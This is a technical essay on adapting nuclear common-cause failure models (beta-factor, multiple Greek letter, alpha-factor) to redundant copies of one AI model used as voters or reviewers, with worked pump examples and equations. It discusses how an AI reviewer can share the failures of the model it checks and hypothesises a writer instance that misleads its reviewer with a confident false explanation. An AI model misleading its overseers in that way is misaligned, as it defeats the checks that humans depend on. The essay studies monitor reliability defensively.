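# Common-cause failure models for parallel copies of one AI model

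## Redundancy, common causes and copies of one AI model

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components from one shared cause within the period that matters. It is the main weakness of redundancy, the practice of installing several components where one would do, so that the system keeps working when one breaks. Nuclear plants, for example, have spare pumps, valves and diesel generators. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, notes that the nuclear industry has led the study of how often such spares fail together. The industry usually models these failures with three related sets of equations: the beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models.

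AI developers have also adopted redundancy. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), for example, describes a scheme that relies on the combined verdict of several language models. The cheapest way to get several checkers is to run one model several times. But copies of one model have far more in common than two pumps do, and it is an open question whether equations made for pumps work for the copies.

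### The arithmetic of redundancy

Take two pumps, either of which can cool a reactor. Each fails to start once in every 100 demands, a demand being one occasion on which the component has to work. Cooling is lost only if both fail, and the probability of that is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

The two failures are independent if knowing that the first pump has failed doesn't change the probability that the second fails. The second factor is then still 1/100, and the probability that both pumps fail is 1/100 × 1/100, or one joint failure in 10,000 demands, which makes the system a hundred times more reliable than a single pump.

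Now suppose that one in ten of each pump's failures comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a bad batch of lubricant. This shared cause disables both pumps once in 1,000 demands, which is ten times the joint failure rate in the first calculation. Including the cases where both pumps fail separately, the system fails about once in 925 demands. Each pump alone is as reliable as before, so testing one pump at a time would not reveal the difference. Only the second factor of the equation changes: the chance that the second pump has failed, given that the first has, is now about 11 in 100.

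Extra pumps do little to help.

| Pumps, all of which must fail | All failures independent | One failure in ten shared by all pumps | Every failure shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

If a tenth of failures are shared, a third pump improves reliability slightly and a fourth barely improves it at all, because the shared cause still disables all the pumps once in 1,000 demands, however many there are. If every failure is shared, even a second pump doesn't improve reliability.

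### Dependent failures and common causes

Two failures are dependent when one changes the probability of the other. The dependence can be negative. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* gives the example of two machines that heat or shake each other. When one is down for repair, the other is under less stress and is less likely to fail. Positive dependence, where one failure makes another more likely, is the kind that usually matters in risk analysis.

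Failures can be positively dependent without having a common cause. If one pump stops and its neighbour then burns out under the extra load, the first failure has caused the second. Engineers call this a cascading failure. Smith and Watson's 1980 definition of common-cause failure, which Rausand reproduces, excludes cascades because it requires each component to fail directly from the shared cause.

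Common-cause failures need not happen at the same instant. In Rausand's example, the humidity rises in a room full of gas detectors. All the detectors become more likely to fail, but they may fail at long intervals, and the event is dangerous only if several are out of action when gas leaks. This is why definitions mention a period of time, though they differ in other ways. The nuclear definition that Rausand quotes requires only that two or more components be in a failed state at or near the same time, as a direct result of a shared cause. The one he takes from IEC 61511, a process-industry standard, also requires that the system fail. The nuclear definition is more useful for estimating risk, because an event that disabled two pumps out of four is evidence about the events that could disable all four.

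### Root causes and coupling factors

A shared cause has two parts, a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause explains why a component failed. Rausand describes it as the most basic cause that, if corrected, would prevent a recurrence. The coupling factor is whatever several components have in common that lets one cause make them all fail.

NUREG/CR-5485, a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide to modelling common-cause failures, illustrates the difference between a root cause and a coupling factor with two relief valves, which open to release excess pressure. A faulty calibration procedure leaves both valves with the wrong setting. The error in the procedure is the root cause, and the use of the same procedure on both valves is the coupling factor.

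The two parts have different remedies. An engineer can correct the calibration procedure, which fixes both valves, or calibrate each valve by a separate procedure. Using separate procedures doesn't remove the error, but it limits the error to one valve, so the other can still relieve the pressure. Unlike the first remedy, the second works against errors nobody has found yet.

Rausand says that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities. His typical examples include the same design, hardware, software, installation staff, maintenance staff, procedures, environment and location. Two pumps from one factory in one room might share most of these but still differ in wear, small manufacturing defects and the date of their last service. These differences are a large part of why pumps so often fail one at a time.

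### Where common causes enter a risk assessment

Nuclear analysts apply these ideas in probabilistic risk assessment, which identifies the sequences of events that could end in an accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and estimates the probability of each. A sequence usually includes the failure of a safety system, and the analyst calculates the probability of that failure with a fault tree. A fault tree is a diagram with the system's failure at the top and its possible causes below, joined by "and" where all of them are necessary and by "or" where any one is enough. The branches end in basic events, such as "pump 1 fails to start", which are simple enough to be given their own probabilities. The analyst then combines these probabilities according to the tree's logic to get the probability that the system fails.

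Rausand shows a small fault tree for two sensors that should detect high pressure. Both sensors can miss it because they break down separately or because of a common cause, which may be solids plugging their shared pipe connection or a miscalibration of both. In this example, the analyst can name the common causes and gives each its own basic event. Usually there are too many to list, or some are unknown. The analyst then puts everything left over into one combined basic event, "both sensors fail from a common cause", and estimates its probability with the beta-factor model or one of its successors. An analyst who leaves out the combined event gets the 1 in 10,000 of the first calculation and can't spot the error by looking at the tree.

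In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn that a modern AI model, unlike a power grid with its generators, transformers and breakers, cannot be divided into smaller mechanisms with known failure rates. When past data are scarce, they have assessors place likelihoods in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Their warning concerns the inside of a model. A system that runs ten copies of a model does have parts, the copies, and an analyst can count how often each one fails without knowing why. The difficulty for such a system is determining how the copies' failures are related.

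### What copies of a model share

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), which distinguishes a model from the larger system around it, notes that the weights usually stay fixed after deployment. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own input and context (the text available to it as it works). *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance in nearly the same way, by a context window and an initial user, and counts even a regenerated answer in a chat as a new instance. The word "copy" is used loosely here, since many instances can run at once on a single set of weights in one computer's memory.

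Instances of one model share all their weights, so any flaw from training, such as a habit of misreading a certain kind of table, is present in every instance. In the terms used for the relief valves, the flaw is the root cause and the shared weights are the coupling factor. Retraining might remove the flaw. Using different models instead of copies would weaken the coupling, though perhaps less than one would hope. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

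The instances often share much of what surrounds the weights as well. The operator may give each one the same system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's own text, and the same tools, such as a search engine or a database. An ambiguous instruction or a wrong database entry can then mislead all of them. The prompt and tools are part of the surrounding system, so an operator can vary them between instances without changing the weights.

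Hosting, meaning the computers and software that run the model, is a more familiar coupling factor. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) reports that a network routing mistake on 14 December 2025 stopped requests to several Claude models from completing for 78 minutes. The models' different weights gave no protection. Hosting can also make instances with the same weights behave differently. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes a period of worse answers from Claude in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs with intermittent effects. InfoQ (2025), reporting on the same bugs, points to the difficulty of running the service on three hardware platforms. Two instances of one model could therefore run on different machines, only one of which has a fault. An outage is easier to notice than a wrong answer shared by ten instances, because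 their agreement looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

### What can differ between copies

The clearest difference between instances is their input. If one instance is reading an invoice while another is fixing a program, a weakness with invoices will show only in the first. Even instances working on the same task may have different contexts, for example because one has been working for an hour and can draw on a long history of its own earlier steps.

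The remaining difference is chance. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software that runs the model normally picks one at random. Two instances with identical inputs can therefore give different answers, one right and one wrong.

Whether this randomness is useful for redundancy depends on how the failures are spread across inputs. Suppose a model gets 1 answer in 100 wrong, and two instances of it do every task. If every task carries the same 1 per cent chance of failure, the instances are effectively independent, and both fail on 1 task in 10,000. If the model instead always fails on the same 1 per cent of tasks, both fail on 1 task in 100, and the second instance adds nothing. Real models fall somewhere in between, but there is evidence that they lean towards the second case. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure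 Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by the same model tend to fail on the same inputs.

Chan and colleagues call separate instances causally independent unless they interact or act on something shared, such as one user's bank account. This is right about causation, since no signal passes between two instances in separate chats, just as none passes between the two relief valves. But their failures can still be almost perfectly dependent statistically, and redundancy calculations require statistical independence.

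### The three nuclear models

The beta-factor model, the oldest of the three, describes all shared causes with one number, the common-cause fraction β. This is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with others. In the pump example, β was one tenth. Fleming (1974) set out the model in a report, *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, and a conference paper followed in April 1975. Also in 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the "Reactor Safety Study", which Rausand and Lundteigen name as the first guideline on modelling common-cause failures.

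The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group, so it cannot represent an event that disables only two or three components out of four. In 1983 Fleming and A. M. Kalinowski addressed this with the multiple Greek letter model, which keeps β and adds parameters for the chance that a shared failure spreads to a third component, a fourth and so on. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, credit the 1987 alpha-factor model to Mosleh and Siu. Its parameters are the shares of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two and so on, which an analyst can estimate more or less directly from a plant's records. Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues (1988) gave the industry a common guidebook, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*.

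All three models are still in use. Rausand calls the beta-factor model the most common, and it is the preferred one in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Analysts of American nuclear plants mostly use the other two, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's failure database and software support the alpha-factor model.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the beta-factor model to three language models that vote on which hazard warnings apply to a chemical. The three models are different, however, and the common-cause fraction is an assumption, varied from 0 to 1. The test data also suggest how identical copies might behave. Each model was given each of nine substances ten times, and the smallest model failed all ten times on three substances and never on the other six. It ran at a setting that removes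 nearly all the randomness from its answers, so this is close to the worst case. Still, β would be about 100 per cent here, compared with the 1 to 10 per cent that the checklist in IEC 61508 yields for hardware such as sensors.

Fleming and his successors designed their models for components that mostly fail alone, in an industry that has recorded its failures for decades. Instances of one AI model may share nearly every failure, and no such records exist for them, so it is unclear whether these failure models can describe them.

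## Deciding what counts as a component, a failure and a shared cause

Every common-cause model starts from counts of failures, especially those that several components had together. An analyst must first define a component, what it means for one to fail, and how close in time two failures must be to count as joint. The analyst must also choose the component group, which is the set of similar components treated as able to fail together. Nuclear engineers have conventions for most of these choices, but there are none yet for instances of an AI model, and different choices can give very different risk estimates for the same system.

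### Three ways to use several instances

The choices depend on what the instances are for, and three invented examples cover the main cases.

A pharmacy sends each new prescription and a list of the patient's other medicines to three instances of one model. All three receive identical text. Each answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the pharmacy follows the majority.

A software company has one instance write changes to its customer database and a second instance review each change before it takes effect. The system fails if the writer makes a harmful change and the reviewer approves it.

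A city council runs 200 instances on unrelated tasks, such as drafting letters, checking building permits and scheduling road repairs. The council's staff are the only backup, since no instance backs up another. They can correct about ten serious errors a day, and the system fails when more than that arrive in one day.

All three organisations run copies of one model, but they need different numbers. The pharmacy needs to know how often at least two of three instances get the same prescription wrong. The software company needs to know how often the reviewer misses the kind of mistake the writer makes. The council cares less about the average number of errors than about whether they cluster on the same day.

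### Where one component ends

A component's boundary determines which parts belong to it. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) includes processors, power supplies, communication modules, displays, software and configuration data in the boundary for digital control equipment. That suits a controller in its own cabinet, but AI instances often share most of these parts. If the boundary of each pharmacy instance included the server that runs all three, one server fault would count as three component failures, and the analyst would need a common-cause parameter to link them. If the server is outside the boundary, its fault is a single event with its own probability.

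A workable boundary for an instance includes the weights, the instance's own context and the random choices made as it writes, but excludes hosting, tools and databases. Including the weights is awkward because the instances share those too.

The boundary also has to match the one used when counting failures. Suppose the pharmacy tests its model with a medicines database connected, and some of the wrong answers come from wrong entries in the database. The measured failure probability already includes those errors, so an analyst who adds "wrong database entry" to the fault tree as a separate event counts them twice.

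A component boundary can also hide a shared cause. In 1998 the packing, which seals a pump's shaft, failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. The two kinds of pump were meant to cover each other's weaknesses, but they shared this part. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the case in its handbook for analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). It advises them not to model such part-level failures explicitly, because the data are too thin, but to treat the omission as an uncertainty. Two AI models from different developers that depend on the same search engine would present the same problem.

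### What counts as a failure, and over what period

A diesel generator can fail to start, or it can start and then stop. Nuclear analysts give each of these failure modes its own component groups and probabilities. AI instances also have several failure modes. At the pharmacy, an instance that gives no answer does little harm, since a pharmacist notices and takes over. A wrong "unsafe" answer leads to a phone call to the doctor, but a wrong "safe" answer can injure someone.

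These failures also tend to have different causes. A hosting fault mostly produces missing answers, while a flaw in the weights produces wrong ones. If the pharmacy counted both kinds of failure together, it might find that the three instances nearly always fail together, when that result mostly reflected outages and was little evidence about dangerous advice.

In the database example, the reviewer can let a harmful change through only if the writer has made one, so the demands that matter for the reviewer are the writer's own harmful changes. Testing the reviewer on errors planted by people could overstate its reliability, because a model may be worst at spotting the mistakes it is prone to make.

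The council needs a criterion for failure that applies to every task, because a bad letter and a bad repair schedule have little in common. It could, for example, count a task as failed if a member of staff had to correct the result.

The time window depends on how the system is used. U.S. plant models commonly require safety equipment to work throughout a 24-hour mission. The pharmacy's window is one prescription, and its three instances needn't run at the same moment. The database's window lasts from when a change is written until it is approved. The council's window is a day because it measures its staff's capacity by the day. But errors that nobody notices need a longer window. If the instances that check building permits misread a new rule, the wrong permits pile up until someone finds the mistake, and then they all reach the staff at once.

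### Choosing the component group

The American standard for nuclear risk assessment requires analysts to consider four coupling factors when they form groups: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. But the NRC says there is no guidance on how to weigh them, so the developers of its plant models rely largely on experience.

A group normally contains only components that do the same job in the same system. For example, the valves on the inlet side of a set of pumps form one group and the valves on the outlet side form another. The members of a group should also have the same total failure probability, Q_t, because the standard equations assume it. Q_t is the probability that a given component fails on a demand, from any cause.

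The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* applies these conventions to real plants. One site has two reactors and five diesel generators, and its plant models contained seven overlapping groups of generators for each failure mode. The NRC recommends one group per reactor, containing that reactor's two generators and a backup that can serve either reactor. The generators come from two manufacturers, but they do the same job and the NRC uses the same failure data for both makes.

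The pharmacy's three instances form a group under these conventions. They do the same job, and if they run at the same settings, they have the same Q_t.

The writer and the reviewer don't. They do different jobs and fail at different rates, so an analyst who followed the nuclear practice would put them in separate groups and treat their failures as independent. The NRC accepts that separating dissimilar generators in this way underestimates the risk, because they may still share maintenance staff and surroundings. For two instances with the same weights the underestimate could be much larger. It is better to do without a group here and write

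P(harmful change takes effect) = P(writer makes a harmful change) × P(reviewer approves it, given that the writer made it).

The company can estimate the second factor directly by collecting the writer's harmful changes and counting how many the reviewer approves.

The council's instances would not form a group in a nuclear analysis either, because they do unrelated work. NRC plant models leave out common-cause failures between different systems, partly because the industry's failure records don't link them and partly because the groups would become too large to handle. The handbook acknowledges that this understates the risk. If the council did the same, it would leave out the risk it needs to know about, which is that instances doing unrelated work could fail from a shared cause.

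The closest nuclear evidence concerns similar equipment at neighbouring reactors. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, the NRC found that only about 10 per cent involved similar components in different reactors. It now tells analysts to multiply the usual common-cause parameters by 0.1 for such equipment until it has better estimates. The finding suggests that similar components are less likely to fail together when they work in different places, and the same should be true of instances with different inputs. But the factor of 0.1 is a provisional figure for generators and pumps, which have far less in common than instances with the same weights, so it doesn't apply to the council.

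### Which instances each coupling factor reaches

Instances can share more than their weights. The table lists the main coupling factors and the instances that each could affect in the three examples.

| Coupling factor | Pharmacy | Database | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | All three instances | Writer and reviewer | All 200 instances |
| Input | All three | The reviewer reads what the writer wrote | Few or none |
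| System prompt | All three | Usually one instance, as their instructions differ | Instances with the same kind of work |
| Tools | All three | Both, if they use the same tool | Instances that need the tool |
| Retrieved documents | All three, if their searches return the same results | Both, if they consult the same document | Instances that consult the same document |
| Hosting | Instances on the faulty machine, or all in a wider outage | The same | The same |

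Input is on the list because it determines whether a shared flaw shows up. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts a checklist that analysts use to score how well a group of components resists common-cause failure. The hardware version gives credit for physical separation, such as a wall that can stop a fire from reaching both of two pumps. The software version replaces that item with input similarity, because separating two computers doesn't protect them from a defect in the program they both run, but giving them different inputs might.

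The writer might attach a confident but false explanation to a change, and the reviewer might believe it. This would be a cascading failure rather than a common-cause failure, because the writer's error would cause the reviewer's. The conditional probability in the equation above covers both kinds of failure, which is another reason to estimate it directly.

At the council, one instance can belong to several groups. The permit instances share a prompt with each other and weights with all the other instances. Shorthill and colleagues discuss a simple example of this overlap, in which components A, B and C share procedures while A and B also share a location. If the analyst puts all three in one group and A and B in another, conventional models can give two different probabilities for the joint failure of A and B, and the analyst may count that joint failure twice.

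The NRC removes overlapping groups wherever possible. Shorthill and colleagues keep them, using a version of the beta-factor model that Kančev and Čepin proposed in 2012. Each group has its own common-cause fraction, and a shared failure always disables exactly the members of one group, so no failure counts twice. This would suit the council better because a bad prompt and a flaw in the weights affect different sets of instances, but it adds one more fraction to estimate for every group.

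### What belongs in the fault tree

Some coupling factors can be modelled explicitly, without a common-cause parameter. If two pumps draw power from one electrical supply, the fault tree can include "electrical supply fails" as a separate basic event connected to both pumps. Parametric models cover the remaining shared causes, using a few numbers such as β to represent many causes together.

In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this rule to separate two kinds of failure in digital control systems. An internal common-cause failure affects redundant parts of the digital system, such as several copies of software that do the same job. An external one is a failure of the digital system that affects other equipment, perhaps in several systems. Ma and colleagues point out that an external failure is a functional dependency,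 which doesn't fit the traditional definition of a common-cause failure, and they say analysts should model it explicitly. Liu and colleagues draw the same distinction and warn against forcing all digital failures into a single model designed for hardware.

At the pharmacy, a wrong answer from all three instances would be an internal failure. An external failure could occur if the council added an instance that assigns work to the others and briefs them. If it misstated a new rule, every instance that received the briefing would start from the same error. The analyst knows which instances those are, so the mistake belongs in the fault tree, along with hosting outages and bad updates to the system prompt. An operator may also have logs from which to estimate how often these events happen.

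### Are the weights one shared component?

One could argue that the same rule applies to the weights. The analyst knows that the pharmacy's three instances all depend on one set of weights, perhaps on a single copy in memory. On this view, the fault tree needs one basic event, "the weights fail", connected to all three instances, and no common-cause model.

The argument is sound for some events. If the operator loads a damaged file or the wrong version of the model, every instance has the problem at once, much as components fail together when they lose a shared electrical supply.

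A flaw left over from training can't be modelled as a single event that fails every instance, the way the loss of an electrical supply stops both pumps. The flaw is always in the weights, but on most prescriptions it makes no difference. The event "the weights contain a flaw" has a probability close to 1, since no real model is flawless, yet the pharmacy's system usually works. The analyst could narrow the event to "the weights contain a flaw that this prescription brings out". Even then, one instance might be wrong and another right, because there is randomness in how instances write their answers. The analyst still needs to know how likely the other instances are to fail when a prescription brings out the flaw.

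Shorthill and colleagues describe ordinary software in much the same way. A program fails when an operating condition, called the trigger, activates a hidden defect. All copies have the defect, but the trigger may reach only some of them. For example, if a maintenance procedure has shut down half of a system, the trigger can affect only the half that is running.

Suppose each of the pharmacy's instances gets 0.8 per cent of prescriptions wrong. The table shows three of the many error patterns that have this average rate. In the second and third rows, the instances err independently of one another on any given prescription.

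| How the errors arise | At least two of three wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All instances are always wrong on the same 0.8% of prescriptions | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| On 1% of prescriptions, each instance is wrong with probability 0.8 | 0.90% | 0.51% |
| On 4% of prescriptions, each instance is wrong with probability 0.2 | 0.42% | 0.03% |

A fault tree with a single event for the weights can represent only the first row. For the third row, its estimate of the chance that all three instances are wrong would be 25 times too high.

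An analyst who uses the single event as a worst case can also slightly underestimate the risk. In the second row, the majority is wrong on 0.90 per cent of prescriptions, more often than one instance working alone. On the difficult prescriptions, each instance is more likely to be wrong than right, so taking a majority makes the wrong answer even more likely.

So the weights belong in both parts of the analysis. A damaged or wrong weights file can be a basic event in the fault tree. Flaws from training need a conditional probability, either taken from a parametric model or measured directly.

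### How nuclear analysts treat identical software

Nuclear plants have faced a similar problem since they began replacing analogue controls with digital ones, because their redundant channels often run the same program. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) analyses a digital system that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. The system has four divisions that can each detect trouble separately. Eight processors, two in each division, compare sensor readings with safety limits. Sixteen logic processors then combine the results and pass on the order to shut down. The case study assumes no diversity in the software.

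Bao and colleagues put processors of the same type into more than one group. For hardware faults, they group the logic processors by rack, by division and across the whole system, because equipment in the same place can fail together. For software faults, they put all sixteen logic processors into a single group, because they run the same program on the same inputs in every rack. The eight comparison processors may receive different readings in different divisions, so they form one group of eight for software faults, plus a group of two in each division.

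The pharmacy's instances are like the logic processors in that they all receive the same input. The council's instances are like the comparison processors, but their inputs differ far more from one another.

The probabilities are less convincing than the groups. For a comparison processor, Bao and colleagues attribute about 43 per cent of software failures to causes that disable all eight and about 57 per cent to causes that disable the pair in one division, which leaves 0.3 per cent for failures of one processor alone. For a logic processor, 43 per cent of software failures are of one processor alone. Logic processors should be less likely than comparison processors to fail alone, because they have identical inputs. The fractions come from a scored checklist, not from recorded failures. *Probabilistic modelling of common cause failures in digital I&C systems* (2021) notes that this is common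 where data are lacking.

Some assessments assume that identical software fails completely together. Bao and colleagues describe one example, the guidance NEI 20-07, which the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, published in July 2021. The analyst assumes that a software fault has disabled the entire safety system, sets the system's failure probability to 1, and calculates how much the plant's risk would rise. The guidance uses this assumption only to estimate how much such a failure would matter. The size of the increase in risk determines how much the designers must do to reduce it. Bao and colleagues object that this deliberately pessimistic method can hide the safety benefits of digital equipment.

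An operator of AI instances could do the same exercise with little effort and without a common-cause fraction. The pharmacy can suppose that all three instances have called a dangerous prescription safe, and ask what would still protect the patient. If a pharmacist checks every high-risk medicine anyway, the pharmacy may be able to tolerate the failure for those medicines. For the others, it needs to know how often the instances are wrong together.

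## The equations of the beta-factor, multiple Greek letter, alpha-factor and shock models

Every standard common-cause model gives the probability that a single cause disables one component of a group, two components, and so on up to the whole group. The models differ in how many parameters the analyst has to supply and in the assumptions that determine the rest.

The models can be compared using four identical pumps, A, B, C and D. Each can cool a reactor alone, and each fails on 1 demand in 100, so Q_t = 0.01. If the failures were independent, all four pumps would fail together with probability 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million demands.

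### The basic parameter model

The basic parameter model has one unknown for each number of components that a cause can disable. In a group of m components, Q_k is the probability, on one demand, that a single cause disables a particular set of k components and no others. For the pumps, Q_1 is the probability that something disables A alone, Q_2 that one cause disables exactly A and B, Q_3 that it disables exactly A, B and C, and Q_4 that it disables all four.

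Pump A can fail alone, with any one of three partners, with any two of them, or with all three. Adding these up gives

Q_t = Q_1 + 3Q_2 + 3Q_3 + Q_4,

and for a group of any size

Q_t = Σ C(m − 1, k − 1) Q_k, summed from k = 1 to m.

Here C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the k − 1 components that fail with A from the other m − 1. The sum is slightly too high because two causes could make A fail on the same demand. The error is negligible at Q_t = 0.01, but it might not be for an AI instance that fails on 30 per cent of its tasks.

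The model has only four unknowns because it assumes the pumps are interchangeable. Each pump is as likely as any other to fail alone, and each pair is as likely as any other to fail together. Without this symmetry, an analyst would need a separate probability for each of the 15 possible sets of pumps, or 1,023 probabilities for a group of ten. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, note that analysts sometimes have to drop the symmetry, for example when components are in different states of health, which makes the formulas much more complicated.

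Instances of one AI model can fit the symmetry assumption better than pumps do, because weights don't wear out. Swapping two of the pharmacy's three instances would change nothing, as long as they run at the same settings and see the same text. The symmetry would break if one instance had an hour of context and the other two were fresh.

Q_2 is the probability that one cause disables A and B but not C or D, though it is easy to misread as the probability that A and B both fail. One cause can also disable A, B and C, or A, B and D, or all four pumps. The probability that A and B fail from one cause is therefore Q_2 + 2Q_3 + Q_4, and coincidental failures from separate causes add a little more.

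The reactor loses cooling only if all four pumps fail, which can also happen in several ways:

P(all four fail) ≈ Q_4 + 4Q_3Q_1 + 3Q_2² + 6Q_2Q_1² + Q_1⁴.

The first term, Q_4, represents a single cause that disables all four pumps. The other terms represent separate causes that coincide. For example, one cause may disable three pumps and another the fourth, or two causes may disable a pair each. Each of these terms multiplies at least two small numbers, so Q_4 usually dominates.

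An analyst could estimate the Q_k directly, and the American standard for nuclear risk assessment allows it. Troffaes and colleagues explain that this is usually impractical because plants often record failures one component at a time, which tends to leave plenty of data on single components and very little on joint failures. The beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models therefore separate Q_t, which analysts can estimate from the plentiful data, from a few fractions that describe how failures are shared.

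### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model sets Q_2 and Q_3 to zero. A cause disables either one pump or all four:

Q_1 = (1 − β)Q_t

Q_2 = Q_3 = 0

Q_4 = βQ_t

With β = 0.1, Q_1 is 0.009 and Q_4 is 0.001. The probability that all four pumps fail is 0.001 + 0.009⁴, or just over 10⁻³, which is 100,000 times what it would be if failures were independent. The chance that the four fail separately, about 7 in a billion, is negligible. The accuracy of the result therefore depends on the estimate of β, and doubling β doubles the probability that all four pumps fail.

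The beta-factor model needs two parameters, Q_t and β, whatever the size of the group. According to the NRC's handbook, the American standard refers to the model only for its least demanding level of analysis, but the model is still useful when information about common-cause failures is limited or missing, or when a simple approach is good enough. Most operators of AI systems are in that position today. An operator can also quickly vary an assumed β to find out how high it could go before the system became unacceptable.

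### The multiple Greek letter model

The multiple Greek letter model starts from one failed component and follows its cause outwards. For a group of four it has three fractions:

- β is the probability that the cause also disabled at least one other component.
- γ is the probability that it disabled at least a third, given that it disabled at least two.
- δ is the probability that it disabled the fourth, given that it disabled at least three.

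If β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, then of 1,000 failures of pump A, the number expected in 100,000 demands, 900 affect A alone and 100 have a shared cause. The shared cause disables exactly one other pump in 50 of these 100 failures, two others in 10, and all three others in 40.

The Q_k refer to particular sets of pumps, so one more step is needed. The 50 failures that A shares with exactly one other pump are split evenly between B, C and D, which leaves 16.7 for each pair. The 10 failures that A shares with exactly two others are split between three sets in the same way. Hence

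Q_1 = (1 − β)Q_t = 0.009

Q_2 = β(1 − γ)Q_t / 3 = 0.000167

Q_3 = βγ(1 − δ)Q_t / 3 = 0.000033

Q_4 = βγδQ_t = 0.0004

The probability that all four pumps fail together is now 0.000401, or about once in 2,500 demands. That is two fifths of the beta-factor result, because only 40 of A's 100 shared failures disable all four pumps.

The multiple Greek letter model can represent partial failures of every size, but a group of m components requires m parameters, which are Q_t and m − 1 fractions. The model is identical to the beta-factor model in a group of two, and reduces to it in a larger group if γ and δ are both 1.

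An analyst would choose the multiple Greek letter model when partial failures matter and there is some basis for estimating the extra fractions. It may also suit expert judgement, since each letter is a probability that an engineer can reason about, such as the chance that a cause that has disabled two pumps has also disabled a third. The model is less convenient to use with failure records. According to the NRC's handbook, the Greek-letter values are difficult to derive directly, so analysts calculate them from alpha factors.

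### The alpha-factor model

The alpha-factor model is based on failure events in the group rather than on the failures of one component. The alpha factor α_k is the share of those events that involve exactly k components.

In the same 100,000 demands, each of the four pumps fails alone 900 times, for a total of 3,600 events. Each of the six pairs fails together 16.7 times, for a total of 100. Each of the four sets of three fails together 3.3 times, for a total of about 13, and all four pumps fail together 40 times. Dividing each of these four counts by their sum, about 3,753, gives the alpha factors.

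| Pumps disabled | Events in 100,000 demands | Alpha factor |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3,600 | α_1 = 0.959 |
| Two | 100 | α_2 = 0.027 |
| Three | 13 | α_3 = 0.004 |
| Four | 40 | α_4 = 0.011 |

Only 4 per cent of the events involve more than one pump, yet β is 10 per cent, because the loss of all four pumps is a single event but appears in the failure history of every pump. Setting β to 0.04 because 4 per cent of failure events were common-cause failures would understate it by more than half.

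To get from alpha factors back to the Q_k, the analyst first works out the average number of components that fail in an event:

α_t = α_1 + 2α_2 + 3α_3 + 4α_4,

which is 1.066 for the pumps. A group of m components has mQ_t component failures per demand on average. Each event accounts for α_t of them, so there are mQ_t/α_t events per demand. A share α_k of these events disable k components, and they are spread evenly over all the sets of that size. Working this through gives

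Q_k = [k / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (α_k / α_t) × Q_t.

For all four pumps this is 4 × (0.0107 / 1.066) × 0.01 = 0.0004, as before. The Greek letters follow from the same quantities:

β = (2α_2 + 3α_3 + 4α_4) / α_t

γ = (3α_3 + 4α_4) / (2α_2 + 3α_3 + 4α_4)

δ = 4α_4 / (3α_3 + 4α_4)

The alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models express the same information. They allow the same partial failures and need the same number of parameters, because the alpha factors must add up to 1. Alpha factors are preferable in practice because anyone with a list of failure events can calculate them by counting.

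### Why the test schedule changes the formula

The NRC's handbook gives a simpler formula:

Q_k = α_k Q_t / C(m − 1, k − 1).

This one is for components that the plant tests on a staggered schedule. The staff test pump A one week and pump B another, and test the remaining pumps straight away only if the scheduled one fails. In non-staggered testing, they test the whole group at once.

The test schedule affects which failures come to light. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, counts the chances to detect failures in a group of three components. Testing all three at once gives three chances to find a single failure, three to find a pair and one to find a triple. A full round of staggered tests gives three, six and three, because a cause that disables A and B could be found when either is tested. Relative to single failures, staggered tests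 therefore reveal k-component events k times as often as simultaneous tests do.

The same four pumps would have alpha factors of 0.90, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.04 under staggered testing. These are simply the shares of pump A's own failures from the Greek-letter calculation, and the simpler formula turns them into the correct Q_4 of 0.0004. Trouble comes from mixing the two schemes:

| Alpha factors from | Formula for | Q_4 |
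|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous tests | Simultaneous tests | 0.00040 |
| Staggered tests | Staggered tests | 0.00040 |
| Simultaneous tests | Staggered tests | 0.00011 |
| Staggered tests | Simultaneous tests | 0.00134 |

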